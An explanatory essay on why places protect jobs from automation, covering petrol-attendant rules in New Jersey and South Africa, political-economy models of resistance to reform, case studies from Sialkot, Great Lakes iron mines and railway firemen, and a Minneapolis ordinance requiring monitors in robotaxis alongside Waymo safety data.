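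The main argument for the ban is safety. The professor in The Conversation says that trained attendants cause fewer accidents, which lowers stations' insurance costs, so lifting the ban would cut prices by no more than a few cents. This is plausible, and it may explain part of the gap between 6.9 cents and 4.4. But the insurance saving should not be subtracted from the 4.4 cents, because Melo compared the prices that stations charged, which already reflect their premiums.

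Prices don't reflect harm that no station's insurer pays for. Attendants in Portland described customers who put diesel in petrol cars, which then needed towing, and one who sprayed fuel all over the inside of her car. These harms fall mostly on the people who chose self-service. A fire could also hurt others, so economists would count that risk as an externality. A ban on self-service also moves some of the risk onto attendants, who breathe in fumes for whole shifts rather than the few minutes a driver would.

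Oregon's legislators gave further reasons, reproduced in Justia's *2015 Oregon Revised Statutes* (2015). One was that elderly and disabled drivers who can't serve themselves have to pay much higher prices where self-service is common. Vandegrift and Bisti's results support this, since they found that New Jersey's ban stops stations from charging different customers different prices. But Oregon now requires stations to keep some pumps attended and charge the same price at them as at self-service pumps, which also protects those drivers and needs fewer attendants. Another reason was that drivers who serve themselves neglect maintenance because no attendant checks the car while it fills, though this argument is weaker now that cars have so many warning lights.

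### Where the attendants have nowhere else to go

The New Jersey calculation assumed that an attendant could find other work at $14 an hour. That would be a very poor assumption in South Africa, where stations have no self-service and official unemployment has been between 30 and 35 percent for most of this decade.

More than 140,000 people worked at South African petrol stations in 2019, most of them as attendants, according to *Petrol stations, workers and the just transition* (Maseko, 2022). Deputy labour minister Sibiya still used that total in 2026, in *Petroleum Industries Employers’ Breakfast Session*. The Mail & Guardian's *Petrol Attendants Strike* put the number of attendants at about 80,000 in 2016, which is consistent with that total. An older estimate from the retailers' association, quoted in BusinessTech's *How much money petrol attendants earn in South Africa*, is not consistent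 with it, as it puts all station workers at only 70,000. Attendants earn around R8,200 a month, according to BusinessTech's *How much money petrol attendants earn in South Africa in 2026* (2026), so the wages of 80,000 attendants would total nearly R8 billion a year.

Keeping attendants at the pumps takes less away from the rest of the economy in South Africa than in New Jersey. If a New Jersey attendant leaves for a warehouse that was short of staff, the warehouse gets more done. A South African attendant who finds another job has probably taken it ahead of somebody else, who stays unemployed, so output elsewhere hardly rises. Even if the attendant could find other work, then, the country gives up mostly the odd jobs and free time of one more unemployed person. These are worth less than the attendant's wage. Economists who appraise public projects call this lower value the **shadow wage**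 and use it in place of the actual wage.

Suppose the shadow wage is R2,500 a month and an attendant serves 2,000 cars a month. The wage comes to R4.10 per car, but the real cost to the country is R1.25. South African attendants also clean windscreens and check oil, water and tyres. If motorists value all that at R1.25 a car, the country loses nothing by the rule. The real cost is about 30 percent of the wage here, compared with about 87 percent in New Jersey on the assumptions above.

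The rule still has costs. Motorists, including minibus taxi operators whose passengers are often poor, pay for the rent, the other R5,700 a month. If motorists kept that money they would spend it on other things, as Bastiat pointed out, and some of that spending would create jobs. There would probably be fewer than 80,000 of them, because much of the price of most goods goes to materials, machines and imports, while an attendant's cost is nearly all wages.

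Motorists might not get the money, though. The government sets the structure of the petrol price, and Maseko reports that stations receive just over 8 percent of that price, from which they pay their staff. Unless officials cut that share, station owners would be the first to gain from self-service.

Unemployment is also a weak reason to protect this job in particular. If a person's time costs the country R2,500 a month at a petrol pump, it costs the same in a clinic or on a road crew. Low opportunity cost is a reason to want people in work and makes the pump rule cheap, but it doesn't make pumping petrol the best work to pay them for.

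These jobs are also not especially secure or well regulated. Maseko finds that only about one in ten station workers belongs to a union, compared with three in ten formal workers elsewhere. Sibiya reports that 55 percent of the 682 stations inspectors had visited in a campaign that began in April 2026 were breaking employment laws. The rule also cannot save the jobs if drivers switch to electric cars and charge them at home. Maseko suggests that stations stop hiring at an agreed date and let the workforce shrink as people leave, since many already treat the work as a stepping stone. However, about 36 percent of the workers are over 40 and may find it much harder to move on.

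## Why do places go on protecting jobs when a better arrangement exists?

If the guesses used for New Jersey are right, drivers could buy out every pump attendant and still be better off. A levy of one cent a gallon would raise about $4,900 a year per attendant, more than the $4,200 of rent each would lose. Yet the state has kept its ban on self-service. Four explanations account for much of why places keep such protections, and more than one can apply to the same place.

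### A few lose a lot and many gain a little

Suppose a parcel depot has 100 pickers, each working 2,000 hours a year, and installs the machine from the earlier example, which saves the firm 8 an hour and leaves the worker 5 worse off. Each picker loses 10,000 a year, and the firm saves 1.6 million. If competition passes all of that saving on to 4 million customers, each customer gains 0.40 a year. The total gains exceed the losses by 600,000 a year, but pickers have enough at stake to attend council meetings and oppose the machine, while hardly any customer would even write a letter supporting it.

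The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of why large groups like these customers stay quiet. Suppose a campaign for the machine would cost 100,000, or 0.025 per customer. That is a sixteenth of what each would gain in a year. But any one customer can keep the 0.025 and still get cheaper parcels if the others pay, so few pay. Economists call this free riding. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, describe free riding as one of the usual explanations for why governments pass up policies that economists consider efficient.

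The firm is also a small group with a lot at stake, and a company the size of Amazon can lobby without its customers' help. So this explanation fits make-work rules that bind a whole trade better than it fits a single warehouse. If every firm has to keep the same unneeded worker, they all add the cost to their prices, and none of them gains much from repeal.

If the pickers have enough influence to stop the machine, they should also have enough to demand a share of the 1.6 million. Any share above 1 million would leave them better off than keeping the jobs, so it is puzzling that they would choose to keep them.

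### Promises that the losers can't enforce

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* that places may go on protecting jobs because a new technology can destroy the influence its losers would need to collect their share of the gains.

Their model has a monopolist who also controls the government, and a rival with a better technology. The monopolist can pay a cost *C* to block the rival, or can let the rival in and tax the proceeds. Let *T* be the income from ruling, *P* the profit from the old technology and *R* the tax the monopolist could collect from the rival. Let *q* be the chance of staying in power after blocking, and *s* the chance after letting the rival in. Then:

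- blocking brings *qT* + *P* − *C*;
- letting the rival in brings *s*(*T* + *R*).

Suppose *T* is 10, *P* is 5, *R* is 8, *C* is 1 and *q* is 1. The monopolist then gets 14 from blocking the new technology. If the technology poses no threat to the monopolist's rule, so that *s* is also 1, the monopolist gets 18 from letting it in and welcomes it. If *s* is 0.5, the monopolist gets only 9 from letting it in and blocks it, even though the technology is just as good. With these numbers, the monopolist blocks whenever the chance of keeping power after letting the technology in is below about 78 percent.

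Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why railways spread unevenly. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany 5,856 km, while the Habsburg empire had 1,357 km and the Russian empire 501 km. Landowners stood to lose from industry in all four. In Britain they could rely on the House of Lords, and in Germany they allied with the industrialists and won tariffs on farm goods. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary obstructed industry because they feared it would bring revolution, and Russia changed course only after it lost the Crimean War. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), Acemoglu and Robinson add that rulers are unlikely to block change when they are very secure or used to political competition. The history is suggestive, but in their 2000 paper they call their account of why these countries differed speculative. Russia was also poor and enormous, which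 would have slowed its railways under any government.

The theory is about rulers, but the depot has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the firm offers each picker 6 an hour for life in place of the lost 5. The union can enforce that promise only while it can shut the depot down, and once the machines arrive it will have hardly any members there. If *p* is the chance that the firm keeps paying, the offer is worth 6*p*, so a sensible picker accepts only if *p* is above about 83 percent. Even an offer of 8, the firm's entire saving, is worth accepting only if *p* is above 62.5 percent. Workers have grounds for doubt. Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, noted that many steel companies were trying to drop pension obligations to people who had retired early in the 1980s.

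Acemoglu and Robinson also note that people who lost only money seldom stopped a technology. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, failed. So the theory applies to groups that have real power and expect to lose it along with their jobs, such as a strong union or the voters of a mining town.

### Nobody knows who will win

Fernandez and Rodrik offer an explanation that needs neither lobbying nor broken promises. Imagine 100 people voting on whether to let their town's main employer automate. Forty of them are sure to gain 0.2 each. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 0.2 and 40 will lose 0.2, but none of the 60 knows which group they will be in. Each of them therefore expects

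(1/3 × 0.2) − (2/3 × 0.2) = −0.067,

and all 60 vote no. The proposal fails by 60 to 40. Had everyone known their own future, the 20 lucky ones would have joined the 40 and it would have passed by 60 to 40. The town as a whole would have gained 60 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2 = 4. Nobody in this story is timid or confused, since each voter simply compares the odds.

Uncertainty can also lead people to vote for a change that leaves most of them worse off. Suppose 10 people are sure to gain 0.3, and of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067. Each of the 90 now expects to gain 0.015, so everyone votes yes. The 70 who turn out to lose are a majority, so they can vote to reverse the change. In the first case the town never tries the change, so nobody learns who would gain, and the next vote goes the same way. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favours the existing arrangement.

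In the first example, the winners could try to win the vote by promising to compensate the losers. If each of the 60 eventual winners gave up 0.14, the 40 losers could have 0.21 each, and everyone would end up ahead. But by then the 60 know they are winners and have the votes to stop paying, which Fernandez and Rodrik see as the weak point of such schemes. Paying before the vote is safer. The 40 sure winners could hand over 0.105 each, which gives the other 60 people 0.07 each, just enough to outweigh their expected loss. People who dislike risk would want more, and the sure winners could offer each of the 60 up to 0.133, at which point they would have nothing left to gain.

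Fernandez and Rodrik's evidence comes from trade policy. In Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, business opposed opening the economy to trade. Authoritarian governments opened it anyway, and business then became the firmest defender of open trade. That fits their theory, but it would also happen if the firms that lost went bankrupt and had no further say. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a published comment with the same title as their paper, argues that a reform gives people a reason to move into the activities that gain from it, and they then vote to keep it, even if fully informed voters would have rejected it at the start. If so, the reforms that get through may last longer than Fernandez and Rodrik suppose, and the bias towards the existing arrangement is weaker.

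### The town pays and customers elsewhere gain

In the depot example, suppose that the town has 1 percent of the firm's customers. For each hour of work that the machine takes over, the picker loses 5, and local shops and the town's budget lose, say, another 1. Customers gain 8, but only 0.08 of that reaches the town. A councillor who correctly adds up the residents' gains and losses finds a net loss of 5.92 and votes no, while a member of the national parliament who counts everybody finds a net gain.

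If every town reasons this way, they can all end up worse off. Suppose 100 similar towns each have a depot and 1 percent of the customers. If they all allow the machine, each town gains 100 × 0.08 = 8 from cheaper parcels and loses 6, a net gain of 2. If they all refuse, no town gains or loses anything. But whatever the other 99 do, each town is better off by 6 − 0.08 = 5.92 if it refuses. Real towns differ more than this, and many have no depot, so a national rule allowing the machine would make some places poorer unless somebody compensated them.

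How a town raises taxes also affects what it loses when employers cut jobs. Schmitz reports that mining towns in Minnesota taxed each ton of iron ore, at about 10 percent of the mine's value. When a mine cuts workers, a town that depends on such a tax loses wages but keeps its revenue as long as the ore comes out, while a town that depends on taxing pay or shop sales loses both.

### A better die in Sialkot

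The best experiment on this kind of resistance comes from Sialkot, Pakistan, which makes some 30 million footballs a year. For *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a metal die that fits more pentagonal panels onto each sheet of artificial leather. It cut the leather cost of each pentagon by 6.76 percent and total costs by about 1 percent, in a trade where profit margins average 8 percent.

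In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. They gave 18 others its value in cash, $300, and gave 79 nothing. They expected the 35 to start using it quickly, and planned to study how it spread to the rest. Fifteen months later only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. When they asked the other firms why they hadn't, the most common answer was that employees had resisted it.

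More than 90 percent of the firms paid their cutters purely by the piece. The new die slowed the cutters down, at least while they learned to use it, so they would have earned less while the owner kept the saving on leather. Some cutters told their owners that the die was no good. Only one firm took up the die enthusiastically without being given one for free. It bought 40 of them, and it paid its cutters a monthly salary and a bonus.

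In September 2013 the researchers randomly split the 31 surviving firms into two groups. At each firm in one group, they offered a cutter $150 and a printer $120, about a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could work with the die. The other group got a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. Each group had 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 in the bonus group adopted it, and none in the other group did. If the bonus had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in fifty.

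The median firm would have saved $413 a month, enough to recover both bonuses in about three weeks. Atkin and colleagues could not tell whether the owners never thought of such a deal or found it too much trouble to change how they paid people. Either way, the owners got their information from the workers who stood to lose. The numbers are small. The die saves leather, not labour, so nobody's job was at stake. Cutters facing a machine that replaced them would presumably have resisted harder and wanted far more than a month's pay.

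### Work rules in the iron mines

For nearly a century, the iron mines around the Great Lakes had little competition in supplying the region's steelmakers, because shipping ore in from elsewhere cost too much. In the early 1980s, steel production slumped in Europe and North America, and Brazilian mines offered ore in Chicago and Cleveland for $12 to $15 a ton less than Minnesota's, which put jobs at the Great Lakes mines at risk.

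Until then, according to Schmitz, work rules at the mines barred machine operators from replacing a fuse or a wiper blade, so they had to wait for repair staff. Repair staff were divided into nearly 30 classifications, and a welder might have to wait for a pipefitter to do something the welder could have done. These rules were a clear case of featherbedding, and they also left machines idle.

Under the threat of closure, miners and their union gave up many of the rules. Output per hour in the American industry doubled between 1980 and 1987. At Minntac, the largest Minnesota mine, repair work fell from over half of all hours to about 28 percent, and output returned to its old level with half the workers.

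Schmitz rules out the obvious alternative explanations. Closing the worst mines explains at most 7 percent of Minnesota's productivity gain, and investment in new equipment was at a record low. At Robe River in Australia, new owners scrapped similar work rules in 1986 without any crisis, and output per hour tripled over about five years. In *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity*, Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez compared iron-producing countries. Steel output fell by about a third around the Atlantic and very little around the Pacific, and productivity rose sharply only in the countries whose mines came under pressure.

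In *Mining Surplus*, Greenwood and Weiss (2013) explain why the mines did not drop the rules earlier with a model in which owners and unions shared a comfortable surplus until competition arrived. Schmitz objects that workers could have had an easier day without leaving the machines idle while furnaces kept burning fuel at 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit.

In his Canadian figures, materials, including fuel and electricity, took about 55 percent of the industry's revenue and labour about 20 percent. At its peak, output per unit of materials was nearly 60 percent above its 1981 level, so each ton used almost 40 percent less material. That saving was worth about a fifth of revenue, or roughly the whole wage bill. Even if the rules had caused only half of the earlier waste, the owners could have offered the miners a great deal to give up the rules.

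Schmitz suggests some reasons why no such deal happened but does not test them. The groups may have disagreed over how to divide the money, doubted that the others would keep an agreement, or feared that the towns would tax the gains away. Without a deal, the miners' wages fell even before adjusting for inflation, and most of the less senior workers lost their jobs. For a repair worker in 1975, keeping the rules may well have been the best choice available.

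### Frey's technology trap

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, applies a similar argument to whole societies. *The Technology Trap* (Frey, 2019) argues that the Industrial Revolution brought great wealth in the long run but devastated many working people at the time, because middle-income jobs withered and wages stagnated. For centuries before that, guilds and rulers had obstructed machines that replaced workers, often because rulers feared unrest, and this kept their countries poor. Emperor Francis I, for example, blocked factories in Vienna (FEPS, *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, 2020). Frey thinks Britain escaped because its government sided with the manufacturers. He warns that workers who lose from automation today may vote to stop it. He also complains that economists judge past technology by what it gives people now and forget the pain it caused (Stanford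 Social Innovation Review, *The Technology Trap*).

Historians have disputed that workers opposed machines as such. An article published by the History Cooperative describes how handloom weavers burned down a Manchester factory with 24 power looms in 1792, but it treats such attacks as part of a wider industrial protest. Workers often accepted new machines, and wrecked some to keep control of their work and resist the factory system. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* points out that Parliament had repealed many older protections and in 1799 banned trade unions. Luddites also demanded minimum wages, lower prices and limits on untrained labour. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot". George Rudé adopted the phrase, as *Understanding Crowd Action* recounts, but put more weight on traditional values and ideas.

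These objections weaken Frey's account of the workers more than his claim about rulers. But if the Luddites were bargaining, letting them do so legally might have allowed the machines to spread with less violence. In that case, Frey's choice between blocking technology and crushing its opponents is too narrow.

A *Book review* of Frey's work, posted on an online forum, objects that guilds and unions are weaker now and that international competition matters more. The iron mines support the second point, since the rules changed only under competition from Brazilian ore. But nobody can import a taxi ride or checkout service, so a city or country can protect jobs in local services for decades without pressure from foreign competitors. If Frey's trap exists today, it is most likely in local services.

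### Resistance as a way of bargaining

People who refuse a machine may be acting sensibly. A picker in the depot who has no power to refuse loses 10,000 a year and gets nothing, while one who can refuse can hold out for anything between 10,000 and 16,000. Until they reach a deal, holding out looks to an outsider like being stuck. Some dockers' unions have sold their consent to machines in this way. But each year of stand-off in the depot wastes the 600,000 by which the gains exceed the losses.

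Others may refuse because they want what the job provides, as many New Jersey drivers say they like being served. Economists should count that as a real loss if the job goes. But anyone can claim such a preference. Treating every refusal as proof of one would mean that no place is ever stuck with a worse arrangement, while dismissing every refusal would let outsiders overrule people whenever their calculations favored a change. People's response to a firm cash offer is better evidence than a poll, though some will refuse in the hope of getting more.

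### Telling a trap from a reasonable choice

A place is in a job-preservation trap if it keeps a job even though the gains from change would cover everything the losers lose, and there is a way to pay them that they have good reason to trust. If either condition is not met, keeping the job is a reasonable choice.

People who lose from automation lose more than it first appears. A picker who loses 10,000 a year and is 15 years from retirement loses 150,000, ignoring interest. A common offer is a year's pay, 40,000, which the picker has good reason to turn down. The firm saves 240,000 over the same period, so it could cover the loss. The town's lost shop earnings and taxes should be counted too, at least when the town has a say. In a town with one large employer and little other work, a picker might lose 16 an hour, more than the firm's saving of 8, so refusing the machine is reasonable.

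| Case | Do the gains cover the losses? | Is there a believable way to pay? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footballs in Sialkot | Yes, within weeks | Yes, cash for showing the skill | Trap |
| Iron ore before 1980 | Probably | Doubtful | Open |
| Depot where other jobs exist | Yes | Only if the money is secure | Depends on the offer |
| Depot in a one-employer town | No | Makes no difference | Reasonable choice |

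Make-work easily passes the first test, because nothing has to replace the worker. If such a job survives, the likely obstacle is that the people who would gain from ending it are too scattered to pay the worker to give it up, or that the worker doesn't trust them to pay.

When the gains from automation would be enough to compensate the people who lose from it, but nobody can convince them they will be paid, they are right to refuse, even though the country is poorer for it. Explaining the economics again won't help. They need money before the machine starts, money held by someone other than the firm, or a promise that is hard to undo. Investors have asked for similar protection. Companies planning ore-pellet plants in Minnesota in the late 1950s realised that towns could tax them heavily once the plants were built. They refused to rely on assurances, and got the state to limit the tax in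 its constitution before starting construction.

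## Does keeping a worker beside the machine block better ways of doing the work?

Unions and councils that agree to let a machine in often ask for a person to stay beside it. For example, dockers' unions have asked for one job per crane, and a majority of Minneapolis councillors want a paid monitor in every driverless taxi. Such a deal adds the expense of a wage, but critics see a larger loss in the improvements it prevents. They argue that keeping the job also means keeping the old layout of the work, and that most of the gain from a new machine comes from changing that layout.

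This argument holds only if reorganizing the work is worth much more than replacing a worker with a machine, and if the protected job gets in the way of reorganizing, which it doesn't always do.

### Electric motors in old factories

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system ran all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

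*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes how factory owners adopted electric motors. In the 1880s they put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts that carried power to the machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. In the 1890s some owners cut the shafting into short lengths, each with a motor driving a cluster of machines, an arrangement called group drive. Later they switched to unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor, and removed the shafts.

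Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production, so the saving was less than 1 percent of total costs. Unit drive was worth far more because it let owners arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Enthusiasts probably wrote many of those reports, but even half that gain would be much larger than the saving on coal.

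Factories took decades to switch to electric motors. The motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, more than half in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929, according to the economic historians David and Wright in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output grew less than 1 percent a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5 percent a year faster, and nearly every branch of manufacturing shared in the speed-up.

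Paul David attributes the delay to the money owners would have lost by scrapping old plants that still worked. Once they built new ones in the 1920s, they could lay them out around small motors. He and Wright credit changes in the labour market as well as electricity. Power from the grid became much cheaper after 1914–17, but mass immigration from Europe also ended, and by the early 1920s hourly industrial pay was 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. That gave employers a strong reason to use labour better, whatever drove their machines.

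The factories are good evidence that the layout matters more than the motor. They are much weaker evidence about job protection, because owners kept the line shafts to avoid the cost of replacing them, not to save jobs. One shoe factory in Maine was still running on line shafts in 1962.

### A fireman with no fire

Steam locomotives needed a fireman to shovel coal and tend the fire. Diesel locomotives have no fire to tend, but American railways kept firemen on them because their union agreements required it.

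In November 1959 the American railways announced a campaign against work rules that they estimated wasted more than $500 million a year, according to okthepk.ca's *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*. Their estimate covered the rules for all 210,000 train crew. Canada's railways had already settled the matter after two strikes and a Royal Commission.

A presidential commission reported in February 1962 that freight and yard engines rarely needed a fireman for safety, according to a later D.C. Circuit ruling, *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R* (1969). The next year Congress imposed arbitration, which it had never done before in peacetime. Time reported that the arbitrators found almost all of the 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard trains "not necessary" and wanted the railways to phase them out gradually. The job still existed in 1985, when, with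 a national strike threatening, another White House panel concluded that trains could run safely without firemen. A union spokesman disputed the panel's findings. The railways had finished replacing steam 26 years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*.

The firemen did not block better ways of running trains. The railways had completely replaced steam with diesels by 1959, with firemen still in the cabs. A firm that has to keep the worker will still buy the machine if the machine's other savings exceed its extra cost. For diesels they easily did, since diesels burned less fuel, needed no stops for water and spent far less time in the workshop. The railways also rebuilt their operations around the diesel. The firemen were a clear case of featherbedding, but their cost to the railways was mainly their wages.

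### What a monitor does to the cost of a robotaxi

A robotaxi offers its owner much less beyond saving the driver's wage. It uses the same streets as a taxi at about the same speed and costs more to build, so a rule requiring a worker to stay with the machine can stop its adoption.

On 1 October 2026 the Minneapolis city council approved an ordinance requiring a person in every driverless taxi (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). The monitor would need a driving licence and would earn at least the minimum wage. According to Rogelberg, the monitor would also need immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. Supporters said that thousands of ride-hailing drivers could otherwise lose their work. They also said that starting in October 2027 would give the city time to study the cars (MPR News, 2026, *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City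 Council vote*).

The mayor, Jacob Frey, vetoed the ordinance, which a spokesperson said he considered "a back door ban". On 15 October seven councillors voted to override him, two short of the nine they needed, and five voted against, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. The ordinance's backers said they would try again, and the council of neighbouring St Paul asked its planners to study the cars and suggest rules, including protections for workers (MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026)).

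Waymo doesn't publish what its cars cost to run, so the vehicle figures here are round guesses. Suppose an ordinary car costs $8 an hour, counting fuel, insurance, cleaning and wear, and its driver costs $20. Suppose a robotaxi costs $18 an hour, because the car is more expensive and the company has to pay technicians and remote support staff. A monitor paid the city's minimum wage of about $16 would cost the company around $18 an hour with payroll taxes and insurance.

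| Cost per hour | Vehicle and support | Person in the car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | $8 | $20 | $28 |
| Robotaxi | $18 | none | $18 |
| Robotaxi with monitor | $18 | $18 | $36 |

Without a monitor the robotaxi undercuts the taxi by $10 an hour, and with one it costs $8 more.

The result doesn't depend much on the guesses. Let *v* be the hourly cost of the ordinary car, *r* that of the robotaxi, *d* that of the driver and *m* that of the monitor. A robotaxi with a monitor is cheaper than a taxi only if

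*r* + *m* < *v* + *d*, or *r* − *v* < *d* − *m*.

If a monitor costs nearly as much as a driver, the right-hand side is close to zero. Here it is $2, so the robotaxi would have to cost less than $10 an hour, hardly more than the plain car. That is very unlikely any time soon, because a robotaxi is a car with sensors and a powerful computer added.

Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to a company statement in *Waymo Is Taking Their Cars Off All US Highways* (Torchinsky, 2026). It has about 4,000 cars, so each gives roughly 18 rides a day. If each car works 16 hours a day, monitors would cost $288 per car per day, or $16 a ride, which is most of a $20 fare. Waymo could use monitors only at busy times, but the cars would then stand idle for the rest of the day.

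The rule would also restrict the design of the car, much as the line shaft restricted the layout of the factory. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, runs vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals, in which the passengers face each other. A monitor who must be able to steer would need a wheel, pedals and a front seat. The car would have to stop every few hours to change monitors. Each additional car would also need its own monitor on board, while a remote worker can help many cars.

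For these reasons the ordinance would probably have created few monitoring jobs. Waymo called it a "de facto ban", and if the company had stayed away, the ordinance would have preserved the jobs of today's ride-hailing drivers instead. Many of the ordinance's supporters wanted that outcome. But an explicit ban would protect the same jobs, and voters could then compare its cost with the cost of other ways to help drivers.

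Some state governments have kept robotaxis out without passing new laws. In February 2026, Governor Hochul withdrew a New York plan that would have let companies apply to run driverless pilot services outside New York City, according to Bloomberg's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). She had put it in her budget proposal a month earlier. Massachusetts dropped a permit clause for such cars. In Minnesota, legislators of both parties agreed in the spring that the state needed rules but disagreed about how the cars would affect safety and the local economy, and it is unclear whether cities have the power to act alone.

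The depot town's reason for refusing a machine explains less about robotaxis, because most riders live in the city that decides whether to allow them, while most of the parcel depot's customers live elsewhere. The main reason here is that drivers are much better organised than riders.

### Would a monitor make the car safer?

Minneapolis councillors also defended the monitor on safety grounds. If a monitor prevented enough harm to other people on the road, the job would not be make-work.

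The best evidence on how safe driverless cars are comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years, from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even tiny bumps, while people often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read the reports on 736 crashes involving self-driving cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have told the police about. Only 22 percent met that standard, and 64 of those crashes involved Waymo cars with nobody driving.

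Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.3 crashes per million miles. That was 68 percent below the rate for human drivers, which was therefore about 4. Crashes with injuries were 81 percent less frequent. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) shows that the results varied considerably by city. The crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, it was 4 percent higher.

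Even if the researchers' judgement led them to count only half the Waymo crashes they should have, the reduction would still be about 36 percent. The study probably understates the reduction, since around half of all crashes go unreported and the figure for human drivers leaves those out.

Empty cars are a bigger problem for the comparison. Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove in California this September. For people who would otherwise have driven themselves, a robotaxi ride therefore involves almost twice the mileage, and the reduction in crashes per mile with a passenger is only about 40 percent. The 68 percent figure is fairer for people who would have taken a taxi, because taxis also drive around empty. Fifty million miles is also too few to compare deaths, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles per traffic death.

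In November 2026 California found a danger that these crash rates don't capture. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another seemed to try to drive around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles took Waymo off all freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". It had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

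Waymo pointed out that the cars on Route 101 had hit nothing and hurt nobody (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also stopped driving on freeways everywhere else while it reviewed the problem.

The study and the order are compatible because Waymo's cars have fewer ordinary crashes than people do but also make some mistakes that hardly any person would make. A crash count leaves out near misses with road crews. Cars that share the same software can also repeat the same mistake, as three of them apparently did at a closure on a single night or day. The study provides little evidence about freeways, because its data end in 2024, when Waymo carried the public almost entirely on ordinary streets.

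A monitor might well have braked at the construction site. But it is very hard to stay alert while watching a machine that is nearly always right. IIHS notes that drivers' attention flags because supervising partly automated cars is monotonous, and that many drivers trust the system too much. A monitor who rode 100 miles a shift for 250 shifts a year would see a reportable crash about once in 31 years. At $18 an hour, a company would spend about $1.1 million on monitors for every such crash, including minor ones. Monitors would not prevent all of these crashes, because Teoh and colleagues found that the self-driving cars were seldom the main contributor.

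The safety argument for a human monitor is strongest on roads where self-driving cars are known to fail, and weak on streets where they have already driven tens of millions of miles. If the IIHS figures hold in Minneapolis, a rule that keeps the cars out would lead to more crashes there.

### The case for keeping people in the work

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson makes the best-known argument for machines that assist people in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He argues that engineers, managers and governments all favour machines that imitate human workers too heavily. Workers whose work a machine can copy are easy to replace and lose bargaining power, so the gains go to the machine's owner. If the machine lets people do something they couldn't do before, employers still need them, and they can demand a share of the gains.

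Erik Brynjolfsson's "The Turing Trap" imagines that an inventor in ancient Greece had built machines to do every job of the time. The Greeks would have had all the pots, cloth and grain they wanted without working, but no antibiotics or aeroplanes, because nobody yet knew how to make them. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from new things rather than from doing the old work with fewer people.

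This is a good argument for better tools, but it does little to justify the monitor's job, since the monitor does nothing a taxi driver couldn't do and has less to do. Brynjolfsson's point is also close to Paul David's, although they start from different concerns. Both think it wasteful to swap machines into an existing process one task at a time.

A company can keep its workers and still change the layout, as Amazon did when robots began carrying shelves to its warehouse pickers. It rearranged the building around the pickers, since a storage area that nobody walks through needs no aisles for people. The new layout wasn't obviously good for the pickers, though, because the pace of work and minor injuries both increased.

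Some firms have taken people out and then put them back. The largest case is Dollar General, which removed self-checkout from thousands of shops. Booths, a supermarket chain in the north of England, decided in 2023 to take the machines out of nearly all its shops after customers complained that they were slow and unreliable. Target, the American retailer, limited most of its self-checkouts to ten items in 2024. Part of the trouble was that cashiers had also been watching the goods, which was easy to overlook until theft rose.

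Similarly, Elon Musk admitted in 2018 that Tesla had automated too much at its California car plant, where the company had torn out a complicated network of conveyor belts because it didn't work. People did the job better even though the layout was new and the automation was ambitious.

These reversals show that a design without people isn't always better. They are weak support for a rule that keeps workers beside machines, though, because the shops and Tesla changed course without one. The shops were losing their own money to theft, so they had good reason to notice. A road worker at risk is neither the company nor its customer, so a regulator has to step in.

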